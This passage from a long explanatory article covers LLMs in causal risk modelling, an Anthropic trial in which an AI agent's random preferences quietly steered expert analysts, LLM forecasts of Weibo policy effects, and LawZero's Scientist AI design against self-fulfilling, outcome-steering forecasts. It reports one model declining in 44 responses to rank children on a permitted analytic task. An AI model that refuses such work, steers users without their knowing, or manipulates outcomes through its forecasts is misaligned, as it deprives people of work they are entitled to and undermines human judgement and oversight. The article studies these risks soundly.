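Code that trains only on screened-out children estimates their risk correctly only if the assumptions set out for statins hold. Conditional ignorability requires that workers did not act on anything missing from the records that also affected the child's risk. This is doubtful if a worker can hear something alarming in a call that the database doesn't capture. In their later simulations of missing confounders, Coston and colleagues found that a method trained only on untreated people underestimated risk at every level. Zhang and Coston's test would have counted that method as correct, because it scored the code on the premise that the assumptions held.

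Overlap fails if the agency investigates every call of a certain kind. Coston and colleagues suggest leaving such calls out of the data, since workers already know what to do with them.

When the request simply told the model which records to use, 2.4% of the earlier models' correct responses and 21% of the newer models' named at least one assumption. A response counted even if it didn't discuss whether the assumption was plausible.

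The newer models usually named an assumption when they had to choose a method themselves. Given the plain description of the child-welfare problem, they did so in 133 of the 139 responses that Zhang and Coston scored for this. When the request dictated the method, they did so in 54 of 150, and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 29 of those. Precise instructions therefore make an earlier model more likely to write the right code, but make a newer model less likely to remind the analyst what could make that code wrong. However, every newer model named an assumption in every response to Version 7, which gave both the method and the ignorability assumption.

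Zhang and Coston advise analysts to state the target, the assumptions and the training records in the request, and then to check the code itself to see which column it uses as the outcome, which records it trains on, how it weights them and how it makes predictions. They have not yet tested this advice with working analysts.

Their test also gave each model a single request with no follow-up. An analyst who asked GPT-6 Astra about its warning might then have received correct code. Nobody ran the code, so even code that used an accepted procedure could have crashed or predicted badly. The child-welfare and healthcare records were synthetic, and models might respond differently to an agency's real files. In 44 child-welfare responses, 43 of them from GPT-5.6 Sol, the model declined to rank individual children, citing concerns about doing so. Zhang and Coston excluded these responses from the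 rates.

### Would an analyst notice?

A randomised trial by Anthropic suggests that analysts often accept a language model's choice of target, which makes the model's default more important. In the trial, reported in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 people experienced in causal inference to evaluate an advisory service for a fictional farming cooperative. The participants worked with an AI coding agent and then recommended either expanding or ending the service.

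The analysis involved four choices, each with two defensible options. One was the outcome measure, which could be either crop yield per hectare or yield per unit of operating cost (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*). The others were how to compare farms, which farms to cover and how to weight them. For each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent made an honest case for that option, and participants did not know that its preference was random.

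In Zhang and Coston's study, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance, and 92% of the time for the outcome measure. Participants who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent favoured the other option than if it agreed with them. When they later explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

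These choices affected the final advice. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's random preferences on the four choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The agent also had a random preference about the recommendation itself, which shifted participants' answers by an estimated 17 percentage points, but the confidence interval included zero. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German news report, notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The late registration matters little for an effect as large as the one on the four choices, but it is a reason to be more cautious about the weaker results.

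Both options in the trial were reasonable, so it did not test whether experts would accept a wrong target. An expert might resist more firmly if the agent proposed something unsuitable. But the agent in the trial drew attention to each choice by arguing for one side. Code that loads the "re-referred" column and fits a model to it does not prompt an analyst to consider the alternative.

According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with AI. The median time also fell from 90 minutes to 65 with AI. Working without AI is therefore not obviously safer, but an agency that uses an AI agent could get cleaner code while letting the agent decide what the code should predict.

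The same report found that experience in the field did not reliably protect participants from the agent's influence. The results of a smaller study, *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma and colleagues, 2026), are slightly more encouraging. In it, 20 professionals thought aloud while using an AI agent on a data science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's work, so they got less done. The participants chose how much to delegate, so the study can't show that delegating caused the errors.

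The Anthropic researchers suggest that agents could present the best arguments for both sides, or ask for the user's view before giving their own. An agent building a risk model could ask whether the agency wants each child's risk under current practice or the risk if nobody investigates. GPT-6 Astra explained the difference between these two risks in nearly all of its child-welfare responses, but only alongside code that had already chosen one of them.

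## Language models asked what a policy change would do

An official can ask a language model directly what a planned change would do. A model may forecast well under the present rules and still be unable to answer. For example, a social network's records may be enough to predict next week's posts but contain nothing about what would happen if the network started paying people to post. A language model was probably also trained on accounts of places that did pay, so it may have information the records leave out.

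### Five rule changes on Weibo

Weibo, a Chinese social network, lets users attach corrections to misleading posts and reviews each note before displaying it. Fan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *No Note Is an Island*, a study from November 2026, collected 42,853 of these notes from a period of nearly three years. During that time Weibo changed the rules five times:

- In November 2023 it let more people contribute and began showing several notes on one post.
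- In December 2023 it started telling contributors whether it had approved their notes, and gave notes more exposure.
- In April 2024 it updated its written description of the rules.
- In May 2025 it began paying 5–50 yuan for eligible approved notes.
- In October 2025 it added labelled responses from companies and made it easier to reuse existing posts as notes.

The researchers asked about four daily figures after each change: notes submitted, active contributors, notes displayed, and an index of likes, comments and reposts. For each figure, they asked whether it rose, fell or did not really change over days 1–14, and again over days 29–90, for a total of 40 questions. Four language models and 12 people familiar with the feature answered them using the same materials, the text of the policy and up to 90 days of earlier figures.

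Fan and colleagues estimated what Weibo would have been like without each change, since nobody could observe it. They fitted a regression with a trend and a weekly pattern to the figures from before each change and projected it forwards. The right answer was "increase" if the actual average was more than 20% above the projection, and "decrease" if it was more than 20% below.

| Share of answers correct | Days 1–14 | Days 29–90 | All 40 questions |
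|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 70% | 63% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 53% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57% | 47% | 52% |
| Human forecasters, average of 12 | 51% | 49% | 50% |
| Always answering "increase" | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Qwen3.6 | 53% | 25% | 39% |

GPT-6 Astra did best in both periods. Gemini and DeepSeek did about as well as the people, and Qwen did no better overall than giving the same answer every time. The human figure is the average of 12 individual scores. A combined forecast from all 12 people might have done better, just as combining models improved forecasts for COVID-19.

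### How much the Weibo scores can show

Some of the effects in the answer key look doubtful. The April 2024 change only updated the documentation, yet five of its eight answers are "decrease". The December 2023 change came 43 days after the November one, so most of the November change's later period includes the effects of both. Comparing results with a projected trend can also mislead. If daily notes had risen from 20 to 30 in the month before a change and then levelled off at 35, the projection would have passed 50 two months later, and the answer would be "decrease" even though daily notes had increased. Fan and colleagues describe the outcomes as associated with the policies and do not claim that the policies caused them.

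Forty questions about five events also provide much less evidence than 40 questions about 40 events would. Nearly everything rose after Weibo let more people contribute and after it began to pay them, and these two changes account for 13 of the 16 "increase" answers. Someone who guessed an increase in every figure after those two changes, and no change after the other three, would have scored 60%. That rule is easy to pick with hindsight, but it shows how much a couple of good hunches could raise a forecaster's score. If the 40 answers were independent, GPT-6 Astra's 67% would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points. If the eight answers for each event were all right or all wrong together, the standard error would be about 21 points, which is more than the model's lead over the human forecasters.

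The last of the five changes came in October 2025, about a year before the test, so the models' training text may also have included news and users' comments about what happened after each one. It could not have included the answer key, which Fan and colleagues calculated themselves.

Another of their tests suggests that forecasting under existing conditions and predicting the effects of a change are different skills. Models had to predict whether a note would get zero, a few, or at least ten likes, comments and reposts. A small model trained on 20,000 past notes put 66% of new ones in the right band. GPT-6 Astra, which was the best at predicting the direction of policy effects, saw no examples and got 32% right, the lowest of the ten models tested. The small model could only sort notes by their likely popularity, so it could not be used to predict the effects of a new payment scheme.

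### Day-by-day simulations

A platform planning how many reviewers it needs will want to know the size of a change as well as its direction, so Fan and colleagues built a simulation of Weibo's contributors. They had each language model propose how a rule change would alter the contributors' behaviour, such as how often they came back. They adjusted the simulation to fit the first 10 or 30 days after the change, then ran it forward another 20 or 60 days.

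The forecasts barely followed the daily ups and downs. For each model and each of the four figures, the average correlation between forecast and reality was between −0.10 and 0.16, where 1 is a perfect match. GPT-6 Astra's simulations were off by an average of 20 submissions a day, the largest error of the four models, and Gemini's were off by 16.

This is weaker evidence against the language models than it seems. They supplied only the starting assumptions for a simulation. The simulation produces smooth curves, and even a perfect forecast of the average level would correlate weakly with noisy daily counts. The comparison also has no simple baseline, such as assuming last month's average will continue, so it is hard to say how bad an error of 16 or 20 notes is.

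### Designing a study of a policy

In *InterveneBench*, Shi, Shi and colleagues (2026) took 744 published studies of policies such as tax reforms and medical insurance, described each policy to a language model, and asked it to design a study to measure the policy's effect, as a policy researcher might. They scored each design by how closely it matched the published study's design. Only 3 of the 45 points depend on the direction of the effect and the reason for it, and none depend on its size.

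GPT-5.1 had the best overall score on 74 papers published in 2025, 0.578 out of 1, but it scored 0.746 on 670 older papers. Its score for direction and reasons was 0.517 on the newer papers and 0.780 on the older ones. Shi and colleagues think the model had probably read many of the older papers during training and was recalling their contents. It may also have read early drafts of some 2025 papers. The true effects are not observed here either, since the published papers contain only estimates.

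The models were particularly weak at choosing a method. Of the 74 newer papers, 42 used difference-in-differences, which compares changes in places that adopted a policy with changes in places that did not. A model that always named this method would have been right 57% of the time. GPT-5.1 was right 49% of the time, and none of the other 11 models did better than 54% on its own. Splitting the work among several specialised agents raised GPT-5.1's overall score to 0.665. It also raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall score, but lowered its score for direction and reasons from 0.427 to 0.233.

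### Pension rules and interest rates nobody tried

More than 300 million people in China work without a regular employment contract and can choose a cheap basic pension, a more expensive one or none. In *Can Large Language Models Anticipate Behavioral Responses to Social Policies?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on a 2019 household survey to predict which option these workers choose. The model scored 0.93, where 1 is perfect, on 2,350 people it had not seen, and averaged 0.75 on four other surveys. Claude Opus 4.6 did about as well without special training.

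These scores measure how well the predictions match choices people made under the rules of the time. The effect of changing the rules is unknown, and Li and colleagues leave it to future work. The general models had probably not read the individual answers, because access to the survey files is restricted, but that matters little because the test contains no policy change.

One of the model's inputs is whether a person had already joined a pension scheme, and for how long. This predicts enrolment well while the rules stay the same. But if a province halves the contribution, someone who had stayed out because of the cost might now join, even though the model's input would still show no history of joining. The model also receives each province's contribution rules, so it can learn that people join more often where pensions are cheaper. But those provinces may differ in other ways, so price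 may not be the reason more people join.

The invented lender needed to know how an interest rate affects repayment, which is just as hard to check. In *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models*, Yang (2024) asked GPT-3.5 how about 800,000 loans from LendingClub, an American online lender, would have turned out at different rates. The paper appeared in August 2026 but is dated June 2024, and GPT-3.5 is several generations old.

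Even under the original interest rates, the language model explained at most 2.8% of the variation in lenders' returns, compared with 3.5% for an ordinary machine-learning model. For the alternative rates, it predicted that 9.7% of borrowers would default, while a statistical model of repayment predicted 6.2%. Yang considers the language model's figure more believable because it is closer to the 12.3% who actually defaulted under the original rates. LendingClub never made these loans at the alternative rates, so nobody knows which prediction is right, and the answer could not have been in the language model's training text.

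Yang also checked whether the answers followed two rules: a borrower who defaulted should still default at a higher interest rate, and one who repaid should still repay at a lower one. GPT-3.5's answers followed the first rule in 85.3% of cases and the second in 99.6%. But each request included the real loan's outcome, so a model could have followed both rules every time by repeating that outcome, without taking the interest rate into account.

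### Changes to AI training, where the effect is measured

Researchers who train AI models can try a change and measure its effect directly, apart from chance variation between runs. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, ran 2,653 such experiments in nine settings, each time altering something like the training data or the learning rate and comparing the result with an unaltered version. They then asked Claude Opus 5 to predict the results of experiments it had not seen. Those results were probably not in its training text, because they came from the researchers' own experiments, although general advice about such changes certainly was.

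The predictions were scored by rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order matches the real order and 0 if the two are unrelated. Across five settings, Claude averaged 0.51 without any past results and 0.77 with results from earlier experiments in the same setting. In a separate test on five settings, past results from other settings raised the average from 0.63 to 0.73.

These records of past results were much more useful than extra thinking time. In one setting, increasing the model's reasoning effort from lowest to highest raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, while giving it the records at the lowest effort raised the correlation to 0.89. All 13 language models in that test improved with the records, and the weakest model with them did better than the strongest model without them.

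Each of these records includes the change the researchers made and its measured effect, unlike the hospital's records in the opening example. Training runs are also easier to study than people, because researchers can repeat the same setup with one change, and a neural network does not read the forecast and react to it.

In one example, a language model avoided an error caused by matching similar cases. Muon is a method for adjusting a model's weights during training, and switching to a version of it had usually improved results in other settings. A simple method that averages the most similar past experiments therefore predicted that a variant of Muon would improve results in a new setting by 0.018 on the researchers' scale. But that setting already used Muon, and the variant worsened results by 0.036. Claude, given no past results, predicted that they would worsen by 0.035.

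### What text contains that a table of outcomes does not

A table of outcomes under one policy can fit many different causes. For example, a useless drug and a powerful one can leave the same recorded outcome rate. Text can rule out some of these causes. Some reports describe the effect of an intervention, such as an experiment in which text-message reminders reduced missed court dates, and a model trained to predict the words of such reports can learn that effect. Text also describes mechanisms. Someone who has read that defendants forget their hearings has reason to expect reminders to work in a city that has never sent any.

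GPT-6 Astra did better on the direction of Weibo's changes than on their timing. This may be because people have written a great deal about what happens when a website starts paying contributors, but the model had no way to read the facts that determine how quickly, and on which days, Weibo's users would respond.

Survey experiments are a good test of a model's predictions, because researchers randomly assign people to see different messages and then compare their answers. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues asked GPT-4 to simulate how Americans would respond in 70 experiments. Its predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85. The correlation stayed high for studies that appeared after the model's training data ended, so recall can't explain all of it. However, the model tended to predict effects that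 were too large, and immediate answers to survey questions are easier to predict than months of behaviour under a new rule.

Field experiments come closer to policy. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy in predicting the results of 276 of them, with lower accuracy on those involving ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. The experiments came from well-known economics papers, which may well have been in the model's training data.

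Training a model on past experiments can improve its predictions for new ones. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on individual responses from 210 social science experiments. In studies it had not seen, its predictions matched the spread of people's answers 26% better than before the training. That gain is in predicting answers under each condition, which is not quite the same as predicting the difference between conditions.

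### Unicorn voices and dinosaur companions

A model can also learn false effects from text, and it may apply what it has read to cases that only sound similar. Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* by giving four models fabricated research papers with claims that no model could have seen before. The papers claimed, for example, that people who listen to unicorn voices are more satisfied with their lives and that people with a dinosaur companion are less satisfied. The researchers then asked the models to estimate the life satisfaction of people described in ordinary terms plus one odd detail.

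Some of the details came from the fake papers. Others, such as hearing messages from mythical beings or keeping an ancient dragon as a pet, were worded to fall at different points between those details. These did not appear in the papers, so the researchers expected a careful model to treat them as irrelevant. But GPT-4o mini, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 predicted lower satisfaction as the wording moved from unicorns towards dinosaurs. When the researchers swapped the papers' claims, the trend reversed. Claude 3.5 Haiku's predictions showed a similar trend, but were not significantly different from those it made without the papers.

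The researchers conclude that the models rely on similar language rather than an understanding of the concepts. This is a strict reading, because the experiment can't show whether the models matched words or drew a reasonable analogy. Somebody who believed that unicorn voices make people happy might sensibly guess that messages from other mythical beings do too. Still, a policy analyst should worry about either word-matching or analogy, since two schemes with similar descriptions can have opposite effects, as with Muon.

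The same researchers also found signs of the problem in real survey data from 64 countries. Three of the four models predicted that more education goes with much higher life satisfaction, although the link is weak among people with similar incomes and health. The models may have learned this from the many texts that describe education as a route to a good life. All four were small or mid-sized models from 2024 and 2025, so larger current models may make this mistake less often.

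### What adapting to change implies about a model

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) presents a mathematical result about what a system must know to cope well with change. An agent here is anything that makes decisions to achieve a goal. It sees some facts about its surroundings and makes a decision, which together with the surroundings determines its payoff. Its *regret* is the gap between the best possible expected payoff and its own. A causal model here states which variables affect which others and with what probabilities, so one can use it to work out what happens if someone changes one of them.

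The theorem assumes that the agent's decision does not affect its surroundings, but that the best decision depends on them, as when deciding whether to carry an umbrella. For almost all such tasks, if the agent has zero regret in ordinary conditions and after every shift in a large set, an observer who knows its decisions after all these shifts can reconstruct the true causal model of everything that affects the payoff. Each shift changes the value of a variable in some fixed way, or does so with a given probability. If the regret is small but not zero, the reconstruction is approximate, and its error grows in proportion to the regret.

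The proof looks for points where the agent changes its mind. Suppose an umbrella costs 1 to carry and saves 4 if it rains, so carrying it is worthwhile when the chance of rain is above 25%. Let r be the usual chance of rain. Someone now makes it rain with probability p and otherwise leaves the weather alone, so the total chance is

p + (1 − p) × r

If the agent starts carrying the umbrella when p passes 6.25%, setting this expression equal to 25% gives r = 20%, so we can infer the usual chance of rain from the agent's choices. We can also infer causes from how the agent responds to other shifts. Lowering the air pressure would change the point at which the agent picks up the umbrella, but pushing down a barometer's needle would not, because the needle doesn't cause rain.

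The theorem therefore applies only to models that succeed across a very wide range of changes. A model that predicts pension choices well under the 2019 rules has succeeded under only one set of conditions, and it could do so by learning only that people who have already joined tend to stay in. Even GPT-6 Astra's result covers only five changes on one website, and a third of its answers were wrong. Neither result is enough to conclude that the model has learned the causes.

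The assumption about decisions fits a forecaster whose predictions do not affect the outcome, but not an official whose chosen policy does. A later paper, "Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation" (cited in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, 2026), seems to remove this limit. Mediation means that the decision affects the payoff by changing the surroundings. Removing the limit would extend the conclusion to policy decisions, but the agent would still have to do well under many shifts.

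The theorem also does not guarantee that training will produce such an agent. Richens and Everitt point out that adapting to shifts like these is possible only if the causal relations can be worked out from the training data. That is usually impossible for a model that learns only from outcomes under one policy. Text about experiments makes it more feasible, provided the experiments resemble the change someone is considering.

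## Scientist AI, a proposed predictor with no stake in its effects

A model that understood causes well enough to predict the effects of a policy could also predict how people would react to its forecasts. If its training rewarded it for being right, it might learn to give forecasts that come true because people react to them. LawZero, a nonprofit that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025, wants to build a system called Scientist AI whose training would not create that incentive.

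### A forecast that causes a bank run

Suppose depositors are nervous about a weak bank and trust a certain AI system. The bank's chance of failing this month depends on what the system publishes:

| Published forecast | Depositors | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | Some withdraw their money | 25% |
| Below 20% | Most are reassured | 5% |
| 20% or more | They rush to withdraw | 99% |

Forecasts of 5% and 99% would both come true. If training penalises squared error on published forecasts, the system has a lower expected loss when it forecasts 99% (0.0099) than when it forecasts 5% (0.0475), because a bank that is almost certain to fail is easier to predict than one with a 5% chance of failing.

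LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* compares this to a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then throws the game. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) warns that the danger is greater if an AI oracle, a system that only answers questions, has a lot of freedom in how it phrases its answers. The scoring rules and competing forecasters described earlier are meant to keep a forecaster from benefiting by steering outcomes. Another approach is to ensure that training never rewards a forecast for the effects of publishing it.

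### An oracle whose answers sometimes go unread

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a *counterfactual oracle*, which predicts what will happen if nobody reads its answer. Most of the time people read the answer and the oracle gets a reward of zero, whether or not it was right. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and scores the answer automatically. The reward is

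reward = 1(hidden) × score(outcome, answer)

where 1(hidden) equals 1 if the system hid the answer and 0 otherwise. The oracle can earn something only when nobody sees its answer, so it gains nothing by influencing readers. With squared error as the score, its best answer is the expected outcome when the answer stays hidden. For the bank, that is 25%.

This forecast would be useful to a regulator who could quietly lend the bank money and wanted to know how likely it was to fail without the loan. But if anyone published the 25% figure, depositors would rush to withdraw and the chance of failure would rise to 99%.

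Armstrong and O'Rourke show the same gap in a small experiment in which a neural network predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. If people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. For a company that would otherwise earn 6, the correct prediction is 6 if nobody reads it, but publishing that prediction raises the profit to 7.8. A published prediction of 10.5 would have come true. The network's error fell to zero on unread predictions but not on published ones. Even a perfect counterfactual oracle would have a mean squared error of about 19 on its published predictions.

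The design has other drawbacks. The oracle learns only from hidden answers, so people must sometimes go without a forecast they wanted. When an answer is hidden, they also can't ask a second oracle the same question, because the first would then be predicting a world that contains the second one's answer. And if they ask whether a medical treatment will work, somebody has to test the treatment even when the answer is hidden. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant that hides answers only in the imagined world the oracle uses for planning, so nobody has to discard a real answer.

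### Separating facts from claims

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes LawZero's design in detail. The core of the design is a Predictor, a neural network that estimates the probability that a given statement is true. For "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", it might output 5%.

Before training, software would sort every record into one of two kinds. Direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven theorems would count as *facts*. Nearly everything else would become a *communication act*, a record that a particular source said something at a particular time. For example, the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards is false, but the dataset would accurately record that the society's website stated it in 2025.

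Whether the claim is true is a separate, unobserved variable, and the Predictor is trained to assign it a probability. If newspapers in ten countries report an earthquake, the simplest explanation is usually that there was one. A second component, the Explainer, proposes unobserved statements that might account for the records. LawZero hopes the Predictor will learn to explain what people write instead of imitating it, since imitation could also teach it people's goals and habits of deception.

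The Predictor is trained to match the *Bayesian posterior*, the probabilities that result from starting with many possible causal models of the world, favouring simple ones, and giving more weight to those that fit the dataset better. The training loss is zero only if the Predictor's answers equal these probabilities. Bengio and colleagues call such answers honest, but the answers can still be wrong if the data are poor. Nobody can calculate the posterior exactly for a problem this large, so a real Predictor could only approximate it.

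### What consequence-invariance rules out

Training is *consequence-invariant* if it never favours one version of the Predictor over another because of the effects of their answers. If developers waited to see whether banks failed after each forecast and trained on the errors, they would reward the forecast of 99%. Consequence-invariant training gives that forecast no extra reward because it uses a dataset completed before the Predictor gave any answers. It also rules out choosing between saved versions of the Predictor by their accuracy after release.

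The Predictor can still learn to answer questions about consequences, including the consequences of its own answers. Training can penalise it for misjudging how a 99% forecast would affect the bank, but not for causing the bank to fail.

Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical version, which requires training to work the same way if someone swaps possible futures that were equally likely at the outset. Their example is a number that starts at 0 and moves up or down by one at each step. The chance that it moves up equals the published forecast, as long as that is between 25% and 75%, so every forecast in this range is correct. A predictor with a goal could steer the number towards 5 by forecasting 75% when it is below 5 and 25% when it is above. Swapping up and down must leave a consequence-invariant predictor's behaviour unchanged, so it could not pull the number towards 5 without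 pulling equally hard towards −5. But it could still hold the number near 0, because that behaviour is the same after the swap.

They require this symmetry of the training process, but not of a partly trained Predictor, whose errors may well be lopsided. They acknowledge that the property is hard to check from the outside and leave the exact relationship between the plain and mathematical versions to future work.

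### The release guardrail

A Predictor without goals could still give a dangerous answer to a user who has them. LawZero therefore places ordinary code, called the scaffold, between the Predictor and the user. The designers first specify a harmful event, H. For each question, the scaffold then does the following:

1. It gets the Predictor's answer, q, and keeps it back.
2. It asks the Predictor how likely H is if the scaffold releases q.
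3. It asks how likely H is if the scaffold releases nothing.
4. It converts both probabilities to *log-odds*, ln(p/(1 − p)), and subtracts the second from the first. If the result is negative, it counts as zero.
5. If the result is at or above a threshold, the scaffold returns "noprediction". Otherwise it releases q.

In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%, and estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to a harm on the designers' list. If the chance of such a harm is 1% with no answer (an invented figure), releasing the answer raises the log-odds of harm by about 3.7, so with a threshold of 1 the scaffold would withhold it.

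The guardrail thus compares two predictions under intervention, where the action is releasing an answer. Because it measures the change in log-odds, it allows smaller increases in probability for rare harms than for common ones. Raising a risk from 0.01% to 0.1% adds 2.3 to the log-odds, while raising one from 40% to 50% adds only 0.4. With a threshold of 1, the scaffold would withhold the first answer and release the second, even though the second causes far more expected harm. Bengio and colleagues also assume that saying nothing is the cautious choice, and note that settings where silence carries risks need a separate analysis.

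### The safety result and its assumptions

With enough training, the Predictor should approach the Bayesian posterior. The main theorem concerns imperfect versions along the way. It calls a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a set limit, compared with never answering. At every step of training,

chance that the Predictor is dangerous ≤ C × R

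Here R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any loss level, counted among randomly initialised Predictors with about that loss. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that the trained Predictor is dangerous would be at most one in a million.

The proof takes only a few lines because the theorem assumes that C exists. Whether C and R are small matters more, but in practice nobody can calculate either directly. Researchers also can't estimate R at the relevant low losses by generating random networks and testing them, because almost none would predict well.

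The argument for a small R is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. Suppose the Predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies, and severe harm would require it to miss the danger in 100 replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors make each error and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues call the 1% illustrative and say that the theorem doesn't assume independence. Without independence, the share could be enormously larger, because a single false belief, such as that flattery never hurts anyone, could cause all 10,000 errors. Bengio and colleagues accept that such a systematic error would be dangerous, but expect it to be rare and see no reason for training to favour it.

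The argument for a small C is that consequence-invariant training contains no signal pointing towards harm. It could still favour dangerous Predictors by accident, if they shared some feature that training rewards.

The safety case also needs the guardrail to work over a series of answers. If ten answers each raised the log-odds by 0.5, all would pass a threshold of 1, but together they could raise a 0.1% risk to about 13%. The theorem measures danger by the posterior's estimates. If the dataset contains no evidence of a hazard, a Predictor that causes it doesn't count as dangerous.

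LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, says the argument does not cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes, or larger agentic systems built on the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues also leave out deployments in which several Predictors interact.

### An honest forecast can still be wrong once published

Consequence-invariance addresses whether training rewards steering, but not whether a forecast correctly describes a world in which people read it. If a Predictor with no incentive to steer were asked how likely the bank is to fail if nobody publishes a forecast, it would correctly answer 25%, but publishing that answer would still cause a run.

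To deal with this, the scaffold can ask about each possible forecast separately, and look for a value of q that satisfies

q = Q(failure | do(publish q))

Q is the Predictor's estimate, and "do" means that the scaffold sets the published forecast. The right-hand side therefore estimates E[Y(a) | X], where the action a is publishing q. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), an earlier overview from LawZero, proposes training the Predictor on questions of the same form. For the bank, both 5% and 99% satisfy the equation, so accuracy alone can't settle which to publish, and the choice determines whether the bank survives.

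Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to the scaffold, which must follow explicit rules that people can audit. It could choose the answer with the lower predicted harm, which here means publishing 5%. This still steers the outcome, but by a rule the designers wrote down. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a rule that ignores consequences, such as choosing the answer that commits least about the future. For a yes-or-no event, that presumably means the forecast closest to 50%, which here is also 5%. But if a run gave the bank a 90% chance of failing instead of 99%, the scaffold would publish 90% and cause the run.

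In other cases, such as the earlier epidemic example, no single forecast comes true. The scaffold would then look for the forecast with the smallest error, but even the best one in that example is off by 50 percentage points, so a conditional forecast would be more useful.

The paper is inconsistent about which answer the guardrail checks. One definition uses an answer that approximately satisfies the equation above, and another uses the Predictor's direct answer. If the direct answer for the bank is 25%, the guardrail would compare a 99% chance of failure after release with a 25% chance otherwise. It would then withhold the answer, but only if the designers had listed bank failures as a harm. A forecast that becomes wrong without causing a listed harm would pass.

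All of this depends on the Predictor knowing how depositors would react. Its dataset ends before its first release, so the data contain no examples of people reading its forecasts, and overlap fails. The Predictor would have to reason from other cases, such as bank runs that followed rumours or warnings from analysts. Bengio and colleagues assume that the same causes operate in the past and the future, and suggest adding small staged examples of forecasts that affect outcomes. Fornasiere and colleagues say that answering such questions accurately "remains an open problem".

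### Retraining on a world that has read the forecasts

LawZero would eventually train a new Predictor on more recent data, including events that followed the previous one's answers. Bengio and colleagues allow this, provided those events enter the dataset as ordinary records for a separate training run. Their theorem covers one run on a fixed dataset, and they do not analyse repeated retraining.

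They point out that a Predictor gains nothing by manipulating future data, because its own training never uses them. But a feedback loop can arise without a motive. The invented lender's retraining drove up defaults, although nobody had intended that. Suppose the first Predictor's forecast of 25% is published for every weak bank, and nearly all of them fail. The new dataset will show that weak banks fail. If it also records the forecasts, the next Predictor could in principle attribute the failures to them. But if every similar bank received a worrying forecast, the records can't show whether the forecasts or the banks' weakness caused the failures. The next Predictor might estimate 99% whatever the scaffold publishes, and once that estimate was published, it would seem to be right.

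Developers could also bring back the incentive to steer outcomes without changing the training code. If they kept designs whose published forecasts had come true and dropped the rest, they would select for self-fulfilling forecasts. The ban on choosing between versions by their accuracy after release would therefore have to apply across generations of the system as well as within one training run.

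### Objections and replies

Bengio and colleagues respond to the objection that a capable model might hold information that doesn't appear in its answers. They reply that the Explainer must put intermediate steps into words and the Predictor must give each step a probability, so a misleading explanation should produce inconsistencies that training penalises. They concede that this solves only part of the problem, because a network could hold information that it can't express as statements.

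Another objection is that outside science and mathematics, nearly all the data would consist of things people have said or written. The Predictor might then learn that "X is true" means little more than "people say X". The proposed answer is that training would force it to estimate the truth of every claim separately, and that one fact can explain many different reports more simply than a separate explanation for each. This is plausible when sources disagree or measurements exist, but less reassuring when every source repeats the same mistake. The proposal treats this answer as an assumption that needs testing.

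A third is that useful science requires action. A system that only studies existing records might fall behind one that can run experiments, and outcomes recorded under one policy are often not enough to identify causes. In response, LawZero would let people or auditable code run searches and experiments and pass the results to the Predictor. The dataset can also include experiments others have already run. But the accuracy argument depends on the data eventually containing enough information about causes, and the safety theorem doesn't cover the code that would gather it.

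### What has been tested

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* contains no experiments. It lists requirements for the software that would separate facts from claims, but gives no finished method. In the one experiment on LawZero's research page, language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activity. That experiment didn't test the Predictor or its guardrail.

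Bengio and colleagues suggest testing whether the Predictor gives consistent answers when researchers paraphrase or translate a statement, and whether it distinguishes "X is true" from "someone said X". They also suggest training many Predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. Finding many would show that R is not small, but finding none would not prove that R is small. Retraining an existing language model with the new data and objective would be a cheaper first step, although the full design calls for training a network from scratch. According to Be Giant's November 2026 article *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.
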